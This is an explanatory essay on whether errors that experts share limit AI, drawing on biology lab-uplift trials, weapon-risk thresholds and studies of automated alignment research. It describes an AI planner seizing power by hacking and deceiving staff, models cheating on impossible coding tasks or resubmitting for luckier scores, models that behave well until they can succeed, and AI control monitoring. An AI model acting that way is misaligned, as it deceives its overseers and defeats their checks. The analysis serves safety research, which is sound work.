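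A capable planner might also choose plans that depend less on untested judgement. Many steps in a plan to seize power, such as breaking into computers or deceiving employees, use skills with much better feedback. The planner could rely on these skills, test officials with small requests before making dangerous ones, and delay any step it can't take back. The plan would still require one final gamble, but that gamble could be much smaller.

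Even human-level planning is dangerous. People with ordinary misconceptions have started wars and overthrown governments, and their failed attempts have also killed many people. A planner as confident as KataGo was about its rings may attempt something that a more accurate planner would abandon.

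## Biology: experiments as a slow and costly check

Biological experiments can expose an error regardless of what anyone believes. If researchers are wrong about what a certain kind of cell needs, the cells die, even if every textbook contains the same error. But this signal is much harder to use than a program crash. Reis-Filho and Chang point out that biological experiments can take weeks or years, cost millions of dollars and still give ambiguous results. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* with mathematics and programming, where a system can produce huge numbers of candidate answers and check each one using almost no resources.

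A biologist whose cells take a week to respond can run only 52 experiments in a year if each depends on the result of the last, while a programmer who can test a guess in a minute can test 480 in an eight-hour day.

An experiment can also fail because someone handled the materials badly, even when the idea is right. Suppose a procedure is equally likely to be right or wrong. A wrong procedure always fails, and a right one fails 40% of the time in skilled hands. After three failures in a row, a skilled researcher can be 94% sure that the procedure is wrong. If a right procedure fails 80% of the time for a novice because of poor handling, the novice needs about 12 failures in a row to be equally sure. So practical skill makes experimental results more informative, as well as making success more likely.

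### How biologists come to share errors

Some errors spread because journals prefer positive results. If 20 laboratories test a false idea, and each has a 5% chance of a misleading positive result, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get such a result. If only laboratories with positive results publish, the literature available to a model will contain evidence for the idea and none against it.

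When researchers find a new gene, software often predicts its function by finding a similar gene in a database and copying that gene's description. If the original description was wrong, the error may eventually spread to thousands of entries, and a model could easily treat the copies as independent evidence.

Biologists also leave a lot out of their papers, such as what healthy cells look like or how hard to shake a tube. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that tests built on charts and images from published papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday laboratory work. A model that learns mainly from papers will have a similar gap in its knowledge.

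The number of human chromosomes is a famous example of a shared error. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48, and textbooks repeated this for more than 30 years. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan used better methods and counted 46. Another group had recently counted 46 several times, but assumed it had missed two chromosomes because 48 was the accepted number, and paused its work when it couldn't find them.

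### The novice laboratory trial

Language models do well on written biology tests, but this doesn't show that they can help someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can in a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. In the trial, 76 people could use only the internet, while 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

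The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus. The main question was how many participants would complete a core sequence of three tasks. Experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) predicted the answer before the results were known.

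| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to complete the core sequence | 12% | 27% |
| Completed the core sequence | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference between five people and four isn't meaningful. But the forecast of 27% implied about 21 successes among the people with models, and chance can't plausibly explain why only 4 succeeded. The forecasters seem to have made the same error about how much models would help, and it took a physical experiment to reveal it. Their estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the results and each other's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Some of that agreement may reflect better evidence, but some may come from copying one another, so it would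 be unwise to treat the newer forecasts as independent.

The models may have helped somewhat. People who had them succeeded at the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

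The trial was also too small to rule out an important effect on the core sequence. Even if models had doubled the odds of completing it, a trial this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

#### Hands or advice?

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This fits the theory that novices mainly lacked practical know-how, which is easier to show than to describe.

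But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations. For one task, people had to choose materials and a method at a computer before starting the physical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Their success rate was therefore 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count of 56.

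We can't tell how the others would have done with better advice, and people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Still, this is good evidence that practical skill wasn't the only obstacle. The mistakes look like ordinary model errors rather than shared misconceptions, since careful examination of the materials' genetic sequences would have revealed the right choice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

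### What this means for newer models

The trial gives a useful estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped untrained people with separate laboratory tasks. It can't set an upper limit on how much 2026 models could help, and it provides very little evidence about experienced scientists. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into a complete project, so the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt.

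Newer evidence comes mostly from written exercises. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either Reflection's new model or a competitor's. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and one outlier strongly influenced the result. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial was too small to support such a firm conclusion. The company says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

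Models' help with computer tasks can also be a poor guide to their help in the laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer tasks as novices with only the internet. That study used models from about the same period as the laboratory trial, so better models can't explain why its figure is higher than the trial's 1.4, although accuracy in the study is not quite the same measure as task completion in the trial.

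Laboratory trials are slow, too. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended, by which time companies had released newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months, separately from the companies' release schedules. It also says that nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

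### What developers concluded in 2026

Before anyone can run a long trial, developers have to decide what safeguards a model needs. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated its model Mythos 5 as having crossed the threshold for known weapons, while acknowledging uncertainty. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusions about whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the two thresholds,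 again with some uncertainty.

Part of the case that Mythos 5 might replace experts came from a crop-protection exercise. Teams of general biologists outperformed teams that included specialists in plant disease, when both had the model. Graders estimated that two days of the teams' work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. However, the graders assessed written plans that nobody had tested on crops. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test the model's biological designs by experiment in any of its pre-release evaluations.

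The case against was that the model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It also tended to accept the user's framing of a problem, and sometimes carried out plans in which it had identified flaws. These habits would help shared errors persist, even those the model can detect.

These judgements are compatible with the novice trial. A well-resourced team has a laboratory and people who know how to use it, so it can test a model's suggestions and learn more from each failure than a novice could.

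### When the answer key is wrong

Experts usually write the answer keys for written tests, which matters especially for the cap argument because the keys can contain errors the experts share. In 1950, a biology examiner would have marked 46 as the wrong number of human chromosomes. Suppose the experts who write a 100-question test share five misconceptions. A model that repeats all of them can score 100%, while one that corrects them all can score no more than 95%. The better model would look worse, and its corrections would lower its score just as five careless mistakes would.

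Using published research instead of experts' opinions doesn't completely solve this. *BioStudyBench* (2026) gives AI agents a question from a recent biomedical paper and has them find and analyse the public data themselves. When the answer is a number, an agent passes if its main estimate falls within the paper's 95% confidence interval. *BioStudyBench* states that this measures agreement with the biomedical paper. If that paper's analysis was mistaken, an agent that analysed the data correctly could fail.

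A similar problem arises in choosing experiments. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

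This probably reveals a real weakness, since laboratories often have good reasons for their decisions. But nobody ran the experiments the agents proposed, so some of their "wrong" choices may have been as good as the laboratory's or better. Checking a doubtful answer key in biology often means doing the experiment, which can cost far more than writing the question.

### Faster and cheaper feedback

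Automated laboratories are the most direct way to give models more feedback. In a project described in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a harmless fluorescent protein, robots tested them, and the results went back to the model. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six months and cut the cost per gram by 40%, from the previous record of $698 to $422.

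*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people chose the problem and set the limits of the search, so the model doesn't deserve all the credit. The biggest improvement came when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and data analysis tools, but people improved two of the ingredients at the same time. The system completed only six rounds in those six months. Robots can run thousands of experiments in parallel, but a model that needs one result to choose the next experiment still has to wait for it.

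Simulators remove most of the wait for experimental results. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a system that proposes several explanations, then picks the experiment that best distinguishes between them. It recovered the hidden rules of simulated systems more often than earlier methods, and with fewer experiments. However, the simulations did not fully include the noise, failures and costs of a physical laboratory, which are much of what makes biology hard. Like a war simulation, a biology simulator can also contain its builders' misconceptions.

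Developers can also train models on the outcomes of experiments instead of on what people write about them. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) presents a model trained to choose which genes to test next based on earlier results. It did rather poorly without those results, but with them it consistently beat general language models working alone. The language models also improved with feedback, but by less. This supports the feedback reply, since the specialised model's advantage came from learning to use measurements. The paper covers only one kind of experiment, though, and someone still had to make the measurements.

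### Which limit is tighter?

For now, the lack of hands-on feedback seems to limit models more than correlated error does. The novice trial found bad advice and practical difficulties, but no clear sign that misconceptions in the literature held people back. In a survey of 300 industry leaders reported in R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, and only 1% in the laboratory. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest the same conclusion.

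Shared errors last longer in biology partly because experiments are slow and expensive. If every false statement in the biological literature were corrected, a researcher whose cells keep dying would still have to find out what was wrong with those particular cells. With unlimited free and instant experiments, the researcher could find the problem and would probably discover many of the false statements too.

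Correlated error matters more in research on new questions, where it affects which experiments people think to try. An automated laboratory won't test an idea that neither the model nor its users consider, and the group that stopped its study after counting 46 chromosomes shows that people can explain away a correct result. If experiments become much cheaper, correlated error could become a tighter limit than the experiments themselves.

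Neither limit is very reassuring about expert teams. A team with its own laboratory can supply the practical skill that a model lacks, and the model can still save the team weeks of reading and planning.

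## AI and alignment research: work judged by human approval

Measurement can settle some questions in AI research, such as whether a program got faster. The feedback reply applies well to these questions, and models have become very good at them. But no instrument can show whether an experiment was worth running, or whether its result means that a model is safe. Researchers mostly rely on one another's opinions to judge this, so a mistake they all make can pass every review. This matters most in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

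### Research that a number can score

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company gives each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

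If every programmer believes that a certain step can't go any faster, a model that speeds it up still gets a better time. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that the result doesn't mean real training runs got 52 times faster. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, because every model started with the same code.

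Some alignment research also has a score. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The score was 0% if the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher, and 100% if it did as well as it would have with correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in seven days, according to Anthropic. A team of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating such research is already practical. But people still chose the problem and the score, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models.

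#### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a broader experiment on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, seeking power, and giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, invented training methods to reduce it, and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, and the agents could see one another's results.

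The researchers measured success on three to five public tests for each behaviour. On each test, they calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the new method had closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The combined score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. Closing 40% of the gap on all three tests gives 40% under either an ordinary average or a geometric mean. Closing 90% on two tests and none on the third gives an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring the hardest test.

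Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each of the ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always worked in simulated conversations where another model tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

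This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn particular tests. The variety of tests mattered, because methods the agents developed against a single test did not generalise. Cheating was rare (39 cases among 1,601 methods) and mostly consisted of resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

The comparison with people is weaker. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours the researchers had addressed. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

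People had also decided in advance what counted as deception or power seeking. If they all misunderstood one of these concepts in the same way, every test could contain the mistake, including the one the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and that agents have no test to improve against when a failure is too new or rare to have one.

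### Research that nobody can score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to improve. These were the main questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

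The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started well, with ideas much like the authors' own first ones. They then abandoned the ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method could work. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

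These results show a large gap between engineering and research judgement, but they don't support the cap argument much. The experts spotted the mistakes easily, so not everyone shares these errors. The AI reviewers had noticed many of them too. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews might serve as a training signal, but we can't tell from two bad papers whether the reviewers recognise quality or simply reject everything.

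Two papers are also a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written both. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A second system, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. Stronger models may do better.

Anthropic has more encouraging evidence about judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, then asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

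The improvement is meaningful because both models faced the same moments. But Anthropic picked those moments because the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge may also favour mistakes that it shares with the models.

### Why approval doesn't show that research is correct

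Some developers hope that each generation of AI will help make the next one safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine how this could fail even if the AI agents are honestly trying to help. The research is supposed to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own goal. They worry that this assessment could be convincing but badly wrong.

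They separate tasks with clear standards of success, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" tasks without them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what a bus looks like, but nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains one. A task is hard to supervise when people systematically misjudge the result.

For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. If they had trained a model by rewarding papers they found convincing, a paper that denied the aether would probably have scored badly.

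Physicists gave up the aether because of experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research has no equally safe way to find its mistakes. Researchers can't put a powerful model in charge of something dangerous just to see whether it misbehaves. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful model.

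#### Errors in single results

Training on approval removes errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose a model's research reports contain ten errors each, of which reviewers would notice five, and training eliminates four of those five. Each report still contains six errors, five of which reviewers don't notice. Because reviewers now find one error per report instead of five, they might think that errors have fallen by 80%, when they have fallen by 40%.

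The report has still improved, so approval has some value. But reviewers will tend to trust the model too much, even more so if training also teaches it to make its errors harder to spot.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make some mistakes that no human researcher would. An agent might save a test for hidden goals as "scheming_test.py", a name that would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could easily fix this but might never think to check the file's name. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

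Current models already misbehave on difficult work. By default, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The testers could easily recognise the cheating because they knew the tasks were impossible, but reviewers of new research usually don't know what an honest result would look like.

#### Errors in the overall judgement

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and researchers run ten tests on it. Each test passes every safe model and catches half of the dangerous ones. If the tests' errors are independent, a dangerous model has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing all ten, so a model that passes them all has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

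Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rely on the same false assumption, in which case every model passes. A model that passes all ten then has about a 9% chance of being dangerous. A hundred more tests that rely on the same assumption would leave that chance at about 9%.

Even if each study honestly reported its uncertainty, readers who treated the studies as independent would be too confident in their combined findings. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all accept the same theory of how models behave. AI agents could make the problem worse, because copies of one model share training and are likely to share assumptions.

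### How strong is this argument?

Human researchers also share assumptions and miss errors, so automated research should be compared with human research rather than with perfection. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but think agents' errors will be harder to find. The evidence so far is mixed. In the two case studies, the experts found the agents' papers unconvincing, and the agents dropped attractive claims when their experiments failed. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to deceive the reviewers. These results are reassuring about those agents but are a poor guide to later agents with far more training to please reviewers.

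Another reply is that scored research can solve much of the problem. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on simulated conversations covering the ten behaviours, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. If weaker models can reliably improve stronger ones this quickly, people will have more time for the problems that have no score. But Sonnet improved the model using the same kind of conversations it was scored on, so the 65% may be too high.

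The best reply is probably that dangerous models will often show warning signs. A model with bad goals may lie about something trivial or misuse a small amount of access before it can do serious damage. Companies can also release models gradually and watch what happens. Early warnings and gradual release give alignment research more real feedback than Bowkis and colleagues suggest, and they say that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. The reply fails for a model that behaves well until it has a good chance of succeeding, and safety assessments are supposed to rule out such models.

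### Two possible remedies

One remedy is scalable oversight, which tries to help people judge work that they couldn't judge unaided. For example, two AI systems could debate whether a study is sound, and a person could check only the step that the disagreement depends on. This should help a great deal with errors that people would recognise if someone pointed them out.

It should help less with errors that people would still make after looking carefully. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will also need difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. People also have to combine the answers, and current methods don't handle answers that could all be wrong for the same reason. A debater might also win by being persuasive, and people in the persuasion experiments were bad at noticing false claims.

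The other remedy is generalisation. Developers would train a model on a related task they can check, and hope it also gets better at the one they can't. They might reward a model for correctly predicting the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better test. But if the existing tests don't distinguish honesty from politeness, the model may learn to predict politeness instead.

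### Does training on checked tasks improve unchecked judgement?

Nobody can directly measure improvement on a task that nobody can score, but researchers can use substitutes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two:

- Tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. Researchers train the model without the experts' help, then ask the experts to grade it.
- Research projects that finished after the model's training data ended. Researchers hide the results and ask the model to continue the work from an earlier stage.

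A fair experiment would take three identical copies of a model, train one on checked tasks and another on human approval, and give the third no further training. If the first copy did best on the hidden answers, training on checked tasks would probably have improved its judgement.

Both methods depend on someone eventually knowing the answer, so neither can detect an error that every expert still makes. Errors that experts once made could be a better test. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1887, the year of the experiment that did most to discredit the aether, and test whether practice on checked problems made it more likely to doubt the aether. Finding enough text that old would be hard.

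#### Evidence that skills transfer

Most published experiments test whether training on mathematics helps with other subjects, which is an easier question. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 models. Gains carried over to other tasks more consistently in models trained with rewards than in those trained to imitate worked solutions, which often got worse at non-reasoning tasks. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found a similar pattern when both kinds of model started from the same point and trained on the same problems, which makes it much easier to attribute the difference to the training method.

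Reward training's advantage over imitation may depend on how long the training lasts. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the finding that imitating mathematical solutions transfers poorly, but got a different result with longer training. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reward training on mathematics damaged other skills less than imitation did, but that its gains outside mathematics were limited.

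#### Evidence that they transfer poorly

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closest to comparing training on checked and unchecked work. They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 questions each. One copy was given mathematics problems and a program that checked its answers, while another was given ordinary chat requests and a reward model trained on human preferences.

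| Training | Mathematics problems solved | Win rate in open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Chat, with learned human preferences | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on checked mathematics raised the chat score, but only to about half the level that training on preferences reached. A model trained on 46 times as many checked questions, from many subjects, didn't close the gap and scored 30.3%. Surprisingly, training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

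However, another AI model decided who won each chat, and Yin and colleagues chose that judge partly because it tends to agree with an established one. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval is a good way to win approval, but it can't show which model would give better judgements on a question where the judges are wrong.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on one kind of task can help or hurt its performance on others. They gave two models, Qwen and Gemma, the same reward training on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

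They suggest, plausibly, that rewards change which strategies a model prefers. Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. Performance on a new task improves if the task needs a strategy that mathematics rewarded, and falls if it needs one that training made rare. Similarly, a researcher's habit of double-checking surprising results would be useful almost anywhere, but a habit of assuming that every question has one definite answer would help in a mathematics competition and do harm in a safety assessment.

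Reward training can narrow the range of strategies a model uses, but it can also bring out ones the model rarely used before. After training, 12.7% of Qwen's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 earlier attempts at the same question. One such strategy could be the one everyone else overlooks.

Developers can also score open-ended work in more detail. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) explains that such work can succeed in some ways and fail in others, so recent methods give an AI judge a list of requirements instead of asking for one overall mark. This should catch more of the mistakes that people know to look for. But if the people who write the list share a misconception, the list will contain it.

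These experiments all measure either tasks with known answers or work that a judge approves of. They make it likely that some reasoning skills carry over from checked tasks, but unreliably. It is still unknown whether training on checked tasks makes a model better at noticing errors the whole field shares, so it would be reckless to rely on this for a safety assessment.

### When a shared error makes AI more dangerous

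Shared errors in safety research can increase the danger from AI, although the cap argument treats them as a limit on it. Suppose researchers all wrongly believe that a model which behaves well in thousands of test conversations will also behave well when it runs a company's computers. Their mistake doesn't make the model any worse at finding software flaws or persuading employees, but it may lead the company to release it.

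Shared errors can also make a safe model look dangerous, which would delay a useful product without causing a catastrophe. But people are more likely to discover these errors, because one alarming test result gives them much more reason to investigate than a full set of reassuring ones. The errors that survive until release will therefore tend to be those that make a model look safer than it is.

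#### Would the same errors slow AI progress?

Researchers who misunderstand how models learn should also be worse at building powerful ones, and some shared errors must have this effect. A field can spend years on an unpromising method, and agents with the poor judgement seen in the two case studies would waste a lot of computing power. Anthropic accepts that making models bigger might not give them good research judgement, and that progress could stall without a new idea.

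But developers usually notice errors about capability. If a mistaken theory leads to a model that scores badly or that customers won't pay for, they will try something else. Anthropic argues that major new ideas are rare and that most progress comes from making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is a company's view of its own work, but it fits how well agents do when they have a score to improve.

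Bad judgement can slow this process without stopping it. If choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' time and AI makes everything else 50 times faster, research as a whole becomes about 14 times faster. Even if shared errors doubled the work needed, it would still be about 7 times faster. A shortage of computing power could reduce these gains, but safety researchers need computing power too.

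Safety research would also get faster, but running more experiments doesn't help much if they all rely on the same false assumption. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

The objection is strongest for flaws that make a model dangerous and annoying to use. Customers complain if a model lies about having finished its work, so developers have a commercial reason to fix the lying. They have no such reason to fix a flaw that never shows up in ordinary use, such as a willingness to seize power if a rare opportunity arises. Errors about such flaws could persist while the model's other abilities improved quickly.

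If capable models almost never have dangerous goals, a mistaken safety assessment will usually be harmless. Nobody knows how often they will have such goals, and researchers could share an error about that too.

Developers can depend less on the answer by planning for a model that misbehaves. In AI control research, researchers set up models to misbehave deliberately and test whether monitoring catches them. The results can be scored, so Chen and colleagues suggest that automated researchers could do this work. Control would protect people even if everyone was wrong about a model's goals, unless the model tried something that none of the test models had. Similarly, after KataGo's developers trained it against one kind of ring attack, it lost to a slightly different one.
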